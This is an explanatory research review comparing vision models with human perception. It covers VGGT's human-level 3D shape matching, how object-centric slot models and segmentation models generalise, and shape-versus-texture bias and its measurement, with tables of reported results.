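3. For each image, they averaged the values of its two pairs, and chose the image with the lowest result.

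Suppose the confidence is 8 for the two views of A, and 5 and 4 for the pairs that include B. The two views of A then average 6.5 and 6. B has the lowest average, 4.5, so the answer is B. The answer is always the image left out of the pair with the highest confidence.

The comparison used about 25,000 trials from more than 300 people. The normalised scores, with standard errors, were:

| | Normalised accuracy |
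|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% ± 3.7 |
| People | 78.9% ± 3.0 |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% ± 4.9 |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (t(20) = −1.67, p = 0.110), but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. The reported t value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in people's favour to 9 points in VGGT's.

These averages cover 21 conditions, the same ones as in the 2024 benchmark except for the four with random backgrounds. Those four would be an interesting test for VGGT because it learned from sets of images that each show a single scene, so a changed background might lower its confidence even when the object is the same. DINOv2 came close to human performance on two of the four in 2024, so leaving them out probably widened the gap between DINOv2 and VGGT.

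Only seven of the 21 conditions use novel shapes, two with greebles and five with ShapeGenerator objects. Bonnen and colleagues report that VGGT was close to people on both abstract and everyday objects, so the average doesn't hide a general failure on new shapes. But two-thirds of that average comes from familiar kinds of object, such as cars and sofas.

### Do people and VGGT find the same trials hard?

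VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would get wrong. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues measured how far the confidence for the pair judged to match exceeded the average for the other two pairs. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People's accuracy rose from 63.0% in the group with the smallest margins to 92.5% in the group with the largest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83.

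A separate measure predicted people's reaction times. For each trial, this measure was the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which comparing the images' codes gave the right answer and still did in every later layer. Trials solved in early layers took people about 3.2 seconds on average, and those solved latest took about 4.2 seconds. The correlation between this layer and reaction time was 0.80.

Both correlations are between group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual trials. After allowing for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was 0.159, which accounts for about 2.5% of the remaining variation. Judging by its very small p-value, this correlation comes from about 1,500 observations, presumably single trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.80, which comes from 19 averages. Still, once we know VGGT's confidence, the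 solution layer adds little to a prediction of how long people will take on a particular trial.

The results show that people and VGGT tend to have difficulty with the same trials, but don't establish that both solve them in the same way. Bonnen and colleagues suggest that the match in timing may reflect shared difficulty. People move their eyes back and forth between the images, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

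### Did VGGT need a bias towards objects?

Bonnen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose learning can produce human-level 3D perception without any built-in bias towards objects. They see this as support for the empiricist side of a long debate in psychology over whether infants need innate assumptions about objects.

The claim is largely right about inductive bias in the narrow sense. VGGT's architecture has no component for finding or representing objects, and its objective concerns cameras, depth and points. That objective does bias the model strongly towards geometry, because training supplies accurate camera positions and depths. People get related information from stereo vision and their own movement, but not as a correct answer for every pixel.

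If inductive bias includes what a model learns from data, VGGT probably has a considerable bias towards objects. Wang and colleagues list several object-centred collections in its training data, although Bonnen and colleagues describe the data as natural scenes. Co3Dv2 and WildRGB contain videos of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and Kubric generates scenes with simulated objects. Another collection contains 3D models made by artists. Wang and colleagues compare it to Objaverse, a public collection of more than 800,000 models according to *Zero-1-to-3* (2023). VGGT was therefore trained on a great variety of shapes seen from many angles. The ShapeGenerator objects were probably not among them, but their smooth lumps and arms may well have resembled shapes in the training data.

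VGGT's image encoder also started from DINOv2, which had already learned from a large collection of images. A proper test of the conclusion would require retraining VGGT without the object collections and repeating the odd-one-out task. Wang and colleagues retrained it with different attention layers and with some of the training signals removed, but they kept the object data in every version and measured only how accurately the model reconstructed scenes.

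Even a success without object data would show only that such learning is possible, not that infants learn this way.

### How much comes from the objective, the data and the readout?

VGGT differs from DINOv2 in its objective, training data, extra layers and how experimenters read out its answers, so we can't attribute the 54.5-point gap to any one of them. The best evidence on the objective comes from smaller networks. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) trained three kinds of network on about 30,000 ShapeNet objects from 13 categories, with 50 views per object. One version of each network learned from single views, and another learned to connect different views of the same object.

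The test used new objects from the same categories. The networks processed each image separately, and the answer was the image whose code was more similar to that of the sample. These are ordinary accuracies with two options, so chance is 50%:

| Network | Learned from single views | Learned from several views |
|---|---|---|
| Light field network | Below 60% | 89–93% |
| Convolutional network | Below 60% | 86% |
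| Autoencoder | Below 60% | 78% |

People scored 89%, and ready-made image models averaged between 68% and 73%, depending on the type. An autoencoder compresses an image and then redraws it. A light field network learns the colour of every ray of light around an object, so its design includes some 3D structure. The versions of each of these networks differed mainly in whether they had to redraw the original view or draw a different one. The convolutional networks are a less controlled comparison, because one learned to name categories and the other learned to give similar codes to views of the same object.

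Learning from several views therefore helps a great deal, even when a network sees one image at a time during the test, but it isn't enough for all new shapes. When O'Connell and colleagues left all cars, planes or chairs out of training, every network did markedly worse on the missing category. On ShapeGenerator objects, in trials chosen because ordinary networks got them wrong, the best network scored 64% and people 65%, or only 28% and 30% when normalised. The networks also succeeded on the same trials as people no more often than chance would predict.

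O'Connell and colleagues suggested that larger collections of 3D shapes might close this gap. VGGT's success on novel objects fits that suggestion, although its architecture and objective also differ.

Training on several views together doesn't guarantee success either. Bonnen and colleagues also tested DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, which, like VGGT, learned to reconstruct scenes from more than one image, but only VGGT reached the human level.

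VGGT does have an advantage over DINOv2 because it processes two images together. It can search one object for the point that corresponds to a point on the other, whereas the DINOv2 test compares two finished summaries. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) gives a sense of how much joint processing matters. Srinivasan and Nordström trained linear probes to detect when VGGT had misjudged the relative position of two cameras. With chance at 50%, the probes scored at most 65% on features from the encoder, which handles each image separately, and about 93% on features from the later joint layers. The first half of the joint layers barely improved the score, so combining the images helped only after further processing.

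Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, found something similar when they mixed photographs of one scene with unrelated ones. The difference between VGGT's responses to related and unrelated images grew through the layers and was largest in the last, although nobody had trained it to separate them. One could measure how much processing the images together helps VGGT on the odd-one-out task by giving it each image alone and comparing the resulting codes, as in the DINOv2 test.

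The readout also affects the score. DINOv2-Large scored 40% with the trained classifier in 2024, but 28.5% in 2026, when Bonnen and colleagues compared its codes directly. The tests used slightly different conditions, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a better readout would close only a modest part of the gap with VGGT.

Confidence may not be the best readout for VGGT either. In Srinivasan and Nordström's study, VGGT's depth confidence scored only 66.5% at detecting the camera errors that probes detected well. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) found in *Can These Views Be One Scene?* that VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and another such model, Fast3R, can produce detailed 3D structure from unrelated scenes or even random noise. A plausible reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that two images show the same thing. The odd-one-out task avoids part of this problem because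 it only requires the matching pair to have higher confidence than the other two pairs.

A weak readout could also make a model look worse than it is. Pi3's confidence, at 62.2%, predicted its camera errors even less well than VGGT's did, but a probe on its features reached 91.7%. Pi3's lower score on the shape benchmark may therefore reflect its confidence output more than how well it represents shape.

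## Do models that separate a scene into objects cope better with unfamiliar scenes?

Separating a scene into objects helps a model cope with one unfamiliar object, because its description of the other objects usually stays accurate. It helps less when the objects are hard to tell apart or the whole image changes. By 2025, segmentation models trained on outlined objects found objects in unfamiliar scenes better than models designed to discover objects without outlines. On several tests, large pretrained encoders with no built-in division into objects do about as well as models that have one.

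### How slots work

Unlike the Schema Networks that played Breakout, an object-centric model has to learn for itself how to divide a scene into objects, using images or video without labels. Most of these models have a fixed number of slots. Each slot contains a code, which is a list of numbers describing part of the scene, and a mask, which marks the pixels that this part covers. A decoder turns every code into a picture, and the model combines the pictures:

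x̂ = Σ<sub>k</sub> m<sub>k</sub> x̂<sub>k</sub>

Here x̂<sub>k</sub> is the picture from slot k and m<sub>k</sub> is its mask. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel. Training makes the combined picture x̂ resemble the original image.

This objective doesn't refer to objects, but the designers expect one object per slot to be the most efficient arrangement, because a small code should describe one object more easily than pieces of several. Many recent models also use slot attention, in which the slots compete for a fixed amount of attention at each part of the image, so when one slot gets more, the others get less.

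Building a separation into objects into a model is an inductive bias in the narrow sense. If a cube and a ball occupy separate slots, giving the cube an unfamiliar texture should change the cube's slot and leave the ball's intact. Using separate networks for colour and shape applies the same idea to an object's properties.

### Which cues do the models use to group pixels?

Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, tested whether such models can find objects and follow them through a video. They compared four:

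- ViMON finds objects one at a time, guided by the masks it predicted from the previous frame.
- OP3 guesses all the masks at once and refines them together. It also models how objects affect one another.
- TBA describes each object by its position, size, depth and appearance, then pastes it into the picture.
- SCALOR works much like TBA but looks for new objects in each cell of a grid.

The main training set had 10,000 generated videos, each with one to four dSprites shapes moving independently over a plain background. The shapes had random colours, and each kept its colour, size and orientation throughout a video. The main score was

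tracking accuracy = 1 − (misses + false objects + identity switches) / objects present

with everything counted over all frames. An identity switch means that an object has moved to a different slot. The score can fall below zero because there is no limit on the number of false objects. These are the average percentages over three training runs:

| Test videos | ViMON | OP3 | TBA | SCALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
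| Like the training videos | 86.8 | 91.7 | 54.5 | 74.1 |
| Heavy occlusion | 67.1 | 85.3 | 37.5 | 58.8 |
| All objects the same colour | 72.2 | 51.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
| Only small objects | 86.3 | 93.3 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Only large objects | 70.7 | 83.8 | 25.6 | 66.1 |
| Objects changing colour | 87.4 | 90.8 | 56.1 | 75.5 |
| Objects changing size | 61.4 | 87.0 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| Objects rotating | −10.4 | 54.7 | 52.4 | 46.5 |

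OP3 was the best model on ordinary videos but lost 40 points when all the objects had the same colour. It evidently relied on colour differences to separate objects, and tended to put objects of similar colour into one slot. Gradual colour changes hardly affected its performance, so it did not need constant colour to follow an object.

Colour was a very good cue in the training videos. Weis and colleagues also tested a simple program that groups pixels by colour alone. It detected 98.3% of objects for most of their time on screen, compared with 96.8% for OP3. However, it also produced about one false object for every real one, which lowered its tracking accuracy to −3.3%. The training objective adds to the problem because leaving out an object that nearly matches the background increases the reconstruction error only slightly.

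TBA, whose training objective penalises large objects, did much better on small objects than on large ones, which it tended to build from several smaller pieces. SCALOR's main weakness was that it often treated two objects that overlapped at the start of a video as one, because it can propose only one new object per grid cell.

ViMON failed on videos of rotating objects. Its training set included shapes at many orientations, so any single frame of these videos could have come from it, and only the change between frames was new. The masks carried over from earlier frames would show the old orientation, which may have caused the errors. When Weis and colleagues retrained ViMON on videos with changes of colour, size and orientation, its accuracy on rotating objects rose to 78.7%. The architecture could therefore handle rotation, and the original failure came from training on objects that did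 not turn.

Occlusion lowered every model's score, and OP3 lost the least. TBA and SCALOR represent depth explicitly, yet they lost 17 and 15 points, not much less than ViMON's 20. People usually perceive a partly hidden object as a whole. In experiments that Peters and Kriegeskorte review, a partly hidden shape influenced later responses as the complete shape did, rather than as its visible fragments did. Weis and colleagues suggest that the models' failure to fill in hidden parts also makes them more likely to merge objects of the same colour. If masks must follow the complicated outlines that occlusion creates, keeping two objects apart no longer makes the masks much simpler.

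The models still relied on colour when it was a poor cue. Weis and colleagues trained new versions of ViMON, OP3 and SCALOR on videos in which each shape and the background showed a piece of a different photograph. All three scored below −85%, and their masks mostly followed colour changes within the photographs. People easily find the shapes from their motion, as expected from common fate, the tendency to group things that move together. The videos contained the motion needed to separate the objects, so the models' preference for colour can't come only from training data in which colour was enough. The training objective, which rewards accurate pixels, is a likely cause, though the models may also have been too small or poorly tuned for such complex images.

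### One unfamiliar object or a whole unfamiliar scene

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested the prediction about unchanged objects directly. They set out three hypotheses:

1. Learning to separate objects without labels produces codes that are useful for other tasks.
2. A shift in one object does not affect the codes of the others.
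3. Object-centric models also tolerate shifts that affect the whole scene.

They trained 200 models of four object-centric types, including MONet (the image model on which ViMON is based) and Slot Attention, on five sets of generated images. They also trained 50 variational autoencoders, which encode the whole scene as a single list of numbers. They then trained small networks to predict each object's properties, such as colour, shape and position, from the models' encodings.

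The results supported the first hypothesis. Most properties could be read from the slots, and models that separated objects more accurately also gave better predictions. The autoencoders usually did worse, though sometimes only slightly.

To test the second hypothesis, the experimenters gave one object a new colour, added a new shape, or repainted an object in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. New colours and shapes rarely affected the masks, but the new texture sometimes made them moderately worse. Predictions for the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate, but those for the changed object often became much worse. Schott and colleagues had found a similar pattern for the properties of a single object.

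Retraining the small networks on the shifted images helped little, so the code for the changed object had probably lost information. The slots therefore confined the damage to that object but did not prevent it.

This supports the second hypothesis, but it doesn't show that slots were responsible. Even on ordinary images, the autoencoders often predicted properties little better than a fixed guess, so Dittadi and colleagues could not tell whether a model without slots would have protected the unchanged objects equally well. The shifts also left most objects easy to separate. The videos with objects of one colour suggest that when objects are harder to separate, two can end up in the same slot and no longer have independent codes.

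The third hypothesis held only in part. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or showing more objects than in training, usually had little effect on the masks. Cropping the image and enlarging the centre often made the masks much worse. Predictions of object properties got worse under all these shifts, and retraining the small networks again recovered only part of the lost performance.

### Do segmentation models now do the same job?

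Segmentation models mark the outline of every object in an image. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argued that these models had largely solved the problem of finding objects. They compared two of them, SAM and HQES, with three slot models built on pretrained features. The test images were computer-generated scenes of 3D-scanned objects, with 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. Neither segmentation model had been trained on either dataset.

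| Model | MOVi-C: separation | MOVi-C: mask fit | MOVi-E: separation | MOVi-E: mask fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Separation measures how well a model assigns the pixels of different objects to different groups, and mask fit measures how closely its masks match the objects. The segmentation models did better on both measures, especially in the more crowded scenes. SAM had 11 million training images, but HQES had only about 151,000, so the advantage doesn't depend on an enormous dataset.

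The result does depend on supervision. SAM and HQES learned from images with the objects already marked out, while slot models have to discover objects through reconstruction. It shows that a bias towards objects currently works better when it is learned from examples of objects than when it is built into the architecture through slots.

A mask shows where an object is but not what it is, so Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object, put it on a grey background and gave it to CLIP. Because CLIP encodes each cut-out separately, changing one object can't affect the encoding of another as long as the masks stay the same. They applied this to photographs and generated images with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land, and used two ways of choosing which cut-out to classify. The first compared the probability CLIP gave the correct label for each cut-out and chose the cut-out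 with the highest. The second did not use the correct label and chose the cut-out that a group of CLIP models classified with the least uncertainty.

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds (worst group) | ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | ImageNet-D, backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| FT-DINOSAUR cut-out, chosen with the label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| FT-DINOSAUR cut-out, chosen without it | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
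| HQES cut-out, chosen with the label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| HQES cut-out, chosen without it | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |

Rubinstein and colleagues present the results that use the correct label only as a test of the cut-outs, and these results are not a fair estimate of accuracy in practice. Without the label, removing the background still improved accuracy greatly on ImageNet-D but only slightly on Waterbirds, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9. Finding all the objects in an image is therefore easier than choosing which one to classify.

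### What do slots add to pretrained features?

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared slots with the pretrained features from which they were made. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 codes, one for each patch, and their slot model condensed these into seven. A second network then used either set of codes to answer questions about generated scenes. The test scenes contained only objects whose combinations of properties were missing from training. These are the accuracies on CLEVRTex, where objects vary in shape, size and material:

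| Share of combinations in training | Small second network: patches | Small second network: slots | Larger second network: patches | Larger second network: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots clearly helped the small network on CLEVRTex, but on two other datasets the difference was less than 2 points either way. Condensing the patches into seven codes without slot attention lowered accuracy on CLEVRTex, so having fewer codes can't explain the benefit. With the larger network, patches did better than slots on the easiest split of each dataset, and the two were practically equal on the hardest split.

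Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalisation, but with the larger network their advantage on the hardest splits was at most 0.4 points. The comparison also favours slots, because the slot models received extra training on images from each dataset and their seven slots exactly match the maximum of six objects plus a background. Vision was only part of the difficulty, since even a network that received every object's true properties struggled to reach 80% on the hardest CLEVRTex split.

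Slots have been less successful as a replacement for the image encoder of a vision-language model. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) trained language models to answer questions using either seven slots or 196 DINOv2 patches. With the larger language model, the best slot model scored 57.3% on images with unusual textures and backgrounds, and DINOv2 scored 58.4%. But replacing the image with random noise still gave 51.0%, so this test barely distinguishes good encoders from bad ones. On a test of matching images to captions, DINOv2 scored 88.1%, slots 83.2% and noise 53.3%.

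Singh and colleagues also found that models with more accurate masks did not always answer questions more accurately. FT-DINOSAUR had the most accurate masks of four slot models but the lowest accuracy on general questions about photographs. Dittadi and colleagues had found that models that separated objects more accurately also produced more useful codes, but they tested much simpler images. Singh and colleagues suggest that adjusting FT-DINOSAUR's pretrained encoder on a fairly small dataset may have damaged its features. SAM and HQES therefore may not provide better information about objects just because they outline them well.

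Pretrained features also seem to matter more than slots when a model has to plan actions. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict the results of actions, such as pushing a T-shaped block towards a goal. When the objects' appearance changed, a model with slots kept the highest success rate, and the success rate of one that used DINOv2 patches fell only moderately. A model trained without pretrained features did far worse.

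Even the small advantage of slots is uncertain, because the slot model used features from DINOv3, a newer version of the encoder than the other model used. Giving both models the same features would settle whether slots help. Every model failed when an object's shape changed. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to physics, since a block with a different shape also moves differently when pushed.

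## Which image features do models rely on when images are degraded or cues conflict?

When shape and texture conflict, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify images by texture, at least on the standard test, while people nearly always go by shape. But that test has serious flaws, and a network's reliance on shape poorly predicts how well it handles unfamiliar images. Networks can learn to recognise objects in badly degraded images, but training on one kind of noise may not help at all with another.

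### Learning one kind of noise at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet-trained networks on twelve kinds of image change, including blurring, lower contrast, random noise and several kinds of warping. Most had seven or eight levels, from intact to almost unrecognisable, but some had only two versions, such as colour and greyscale. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as bottle, dog or elephant. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but together they produced 82,880 trials.

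People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on the other ten changes, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blurring and rotation.

To test whether the networks did poorly only because they hadn't been trained on distorted images, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on such images. Two of the distortions look very similar to people: uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white. The table shows accuracy at a medium noise level; chance is 6.25%.

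| Trained on | Ordinary photographs | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Everything except uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| (People) | 88.5% | 45.6% | Not tested |

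A network trained only on images with uniform noise easily outperformed people on such images, so the architecture can handle that distortion. But the same network performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. It also failed on ordinary photographs, perhaps partly because its training images were all grey and low in contrast. Training on many distortions at once hardly helped with a distortion left out of training.

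The comparison has no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons led Geirhos and colleagues to expect people to perform similarly with both kinds of noise. People have also seen objects through rain and snow all their lives, although they are unlikely to have practised on these exact distortions.

### Which class is mistaken for which?

As the images became more degraded, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 called almost every object a bottle.

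Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed these data to see whether confusions run equally in both directions. Suppose a network calls 30% of elephants bottles but only 4% of bottles elephants. The difference for this pair is 0.26, and a plain accuracy score would hide it. Sixteen categories make 120 pairs, which the researchers summarised with two numbers:

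- Breadth is the share of pairs whose two confusion rates differ.
- Strength is the average difference among those pairs.

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had weak one-way confusions between many pairs of categories, while the networks had strong ones between fewer pairs. The category that attracted most of the errors changed more from one distortion to another for the networks than for people, so the networks were not simply biased towards one category.

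The three standard networks did not differ significantly from people in average accuracy, and Caglar and colleagues conclude that the pattern of confusions reveals a bias that accuracy does not. But accuracy varies so much between mild and severe distortions that this comparison could easily miss a real difference, and the original study found people more accurate on most of the changes. If the networks did make more errors, that alone could produce larger one-way confusions. It can't fully explain the result, because the networks' confusions were also more one-sided on a measure that adjusts for the size of the errors.

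The strength result is more reliable than the breadth result. Every individual observer had an average strength between 0.024 and 0.043, while the standard networks all scored at least 0.121. A pair counts towards breadth however small the difference, so having more answers tends to raise the score. Individual observers had lower breadth than the group, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to each observer completing fewer trials.

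Training on distorted images made the networks' confusions weaker than people's, but they were still narrower. The researchers also tested 15 newer architectures, including vision transformers and CLIP, and every family had narrower and stronger confusions than people's. This was true even of the models that agreed best with people on error consistency, the measure that Ollikka and colleagues used.

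Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the pattern of confusions affects how well a system copes with distortion. They treated each system as a noisy channel and estimated how much information its answers preserve about the true category at each tolerated level of error. In the real data, accuracy explained most of the relationship between this measure and one-sided confusions. In simulations that controlled for accuracy, making broad, weak confusions more one-sided preserved more information, while doing so for concentrated confusions preserved less. The evidence that the pattern matters independently of accuracy therefore comes mainly from simulations.

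### Setting shape against texture

Confusions show which classes a model mistakes for one another, but not which image features lead to those mistakes. One way to identify the features is to test the model on images where two features indicate different answers, like the large red circle in the circles-and-squares example.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with shape and texture. They had first tested silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and networks did much worse on them than people. But these pictures look nothing like the photographs that the networks had trained on, so the networks might have failed for that reason alone. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make more natural-looking images:

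1. They took a photograph of an object, such as a cat, and a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin. For manufactured objects, the texture was often a picture filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.
2. A trained network turned both pictures into features. The features at each position represent the cat's form, while correlations between features across the whole picture represent the texture of the skin.
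3. A program adjusted the pixels of a new image until its features resembled the cat's and its correlations resembled those of the elephant skin.

This produced 1,280 images, 80 for each of the same 16 categories. All the original pictures were ones that the four test networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw the images briefly and clicked on whichever category they saw, with instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

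shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Suppose a network answers with the shape category for 200 images, the texture category for 600 and some other category for 480. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 25%, since the calculation excludes the 480 other answers.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
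| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helps predict the category, but most of the object's shape remains. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet rather than from the architecture.

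This shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to use shape, but it may still have a preference of its own. Texture is useless for classifying Stylized-ImageNet, so the network has to use other features. To measure inductive bias in the narrow sense, the training images would need to make shape and texture equally useful. ImageNet may not meet this condition, since texture alone is enough to classify many of its images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on the stylised images instead, the figure was only 10%.

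The network trained on stylised images also did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all the distortions in the test, although it had trained on none of them. The exception was blurring, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges. Training on noise had brought no such general improvement. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying on shape explained the stylised network's improvement, because noise, rain or snow easily disrupts local texture but leaves an object's overall shape fairly intact.

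### Does relying on shape make a network more robust?

Stylised training changes more than shape bias, so shape bias may not be the reason it improves performance on distorted images. The network is trained on images in thousands of painting styles, which may make it less sensitive to changes in fine detail whether or not it relies more on shape.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a general relationship across 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without extra data, so they differed in training method but not in architecture. The researchers measured accuracy on four kinds of test:

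- photographs similar to ImageNet's training set
- corrupted or unusually difficult photographs
- drawings, paintings and stylised images
- adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network

Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs, with no major exceptions. On the other tests, the relationship between shape bias and accuracy depended on the training method. Among networks trained on adversarial images, those that relied about equally on shape and texture did best on drawings and adversarial images. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately related to accuracy on drawings and other renditions, but not to accuracy on corrupted photographs.

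Gavrikov and Keuper also examined whether models rely on fine or coarse detail, and the range of detail sizes at which noise disrupts recognition. Neither measure explained all four kinds of generalisation. Models that relied more on fine detail usually did better, except on adversarial images, although people can barely recognise pictures that contain only fine detail. The researchers warn that the models' better results could reflect shortcuts in the datasets instead of better vision.

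These results are good evidence against using shape bias as a general measure of robustness, though Gavrikov and Keuper accept that a bias may help in combination with others. Their evidence is correlational, and the adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another. But the paper also cites an earlier training method that increased shape bias without improving performance on corrupted images, which makes it harder to attribute the success of stylised training to shape alone.

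### Is the conflict test reliable?

The weak relationship between shape bias and generalisation might also be due to a poor measure of shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found three main problems with the cue-conflict test.

Style transfer can leave one cue unclear or weaker than the other. For example, elephant skin texture can make a keyboard's outline impossible to see. In one study, 88 participants agreed fairly well about the shapes in the conflict images (κ = 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (κ = 0.29). Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

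The ratio also doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that chooses the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that chooses them for 80% and 20%. Training could therefore raise a network's shape bias only by making it worse at recognising texture. Storing a network's weights with less numerical precision may have this effect. Kim and colleagues found that lower precision increased shape bias on the conflict images but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

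Finally, the test ignores most of the answers an ImageNet classifier can give. If a classifier's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a rabbit category counts the answer as "cat". When restricted to the test's categories, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on average gave the shape category for 20% of conflict images and the texture category for 30%. With all the labels available, the figures were 4% and 21%. Based on these averages, shape bias would fall from about 40% to 16%, so correcting this problem alone would make the networks look more biased towards texture.

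#### A proposed repair

Kim and colleagues made a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, have a distinctive texture. The images present each cue as purely as possible, and people agreed much more on both the shapes (κ = 0.98) and the textures (κ = 0.80).

The new score uses a model's full ranking of possible labels:

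sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

If a model ranks the correct label first, second and fourth for three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. The test measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately, which shows how well the model handles each cue. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, and it shows which cue the model handles better.

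On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture. Its texture score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Training methods meant to encourage the use of shape all increased shape preference, but adversarial training had no significant effect. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

On conflict images, Gavrikov and Keuper found that among networks with the same architecture, more accurate ones have a stronger texture preference. Among networks with different architectures but the same training method, more accurate ones have a stronger shape preference. On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference rises with accuracy in both comparisons, and Kim and colleagues argue that this resolves the contradiction in earlier work.

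The revised test has clearer images and a more informative score, but it measures how well a model recognises shape and texture separately, not which one it relies on when they conflict. A ResNet-50 could recognise both equally well and still classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. The shape and texture categories also differ, so part of any measured preference may arise because hourglasses are easier or harder to recognise than strawberries.

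The evidence that the new test is more accurate is also partly circular, because it relies on the expectation that certain training methods increase the use of shape, which a test of shape bias should itself establish. A better conflict test would keep the disagreement between cues, use only images in which people can identify both cues, and report shape and texture choices separately over the full set of labels.

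### A preferred feature or a preference for stored examples?

Learners can differ both in which features they prefer, such as texture over shape, and in how many they use. A rule-based learner uses only the fewest features needed to explain the labels, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new item with stored examples on every feature. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) presents a test that separates a preference for particular features from a bias toward rules or exemplars.

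Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees one of three training sets and then has to name a green circle, which is a dax.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Example-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the preferred feature | Depends on the preferred feature |
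| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

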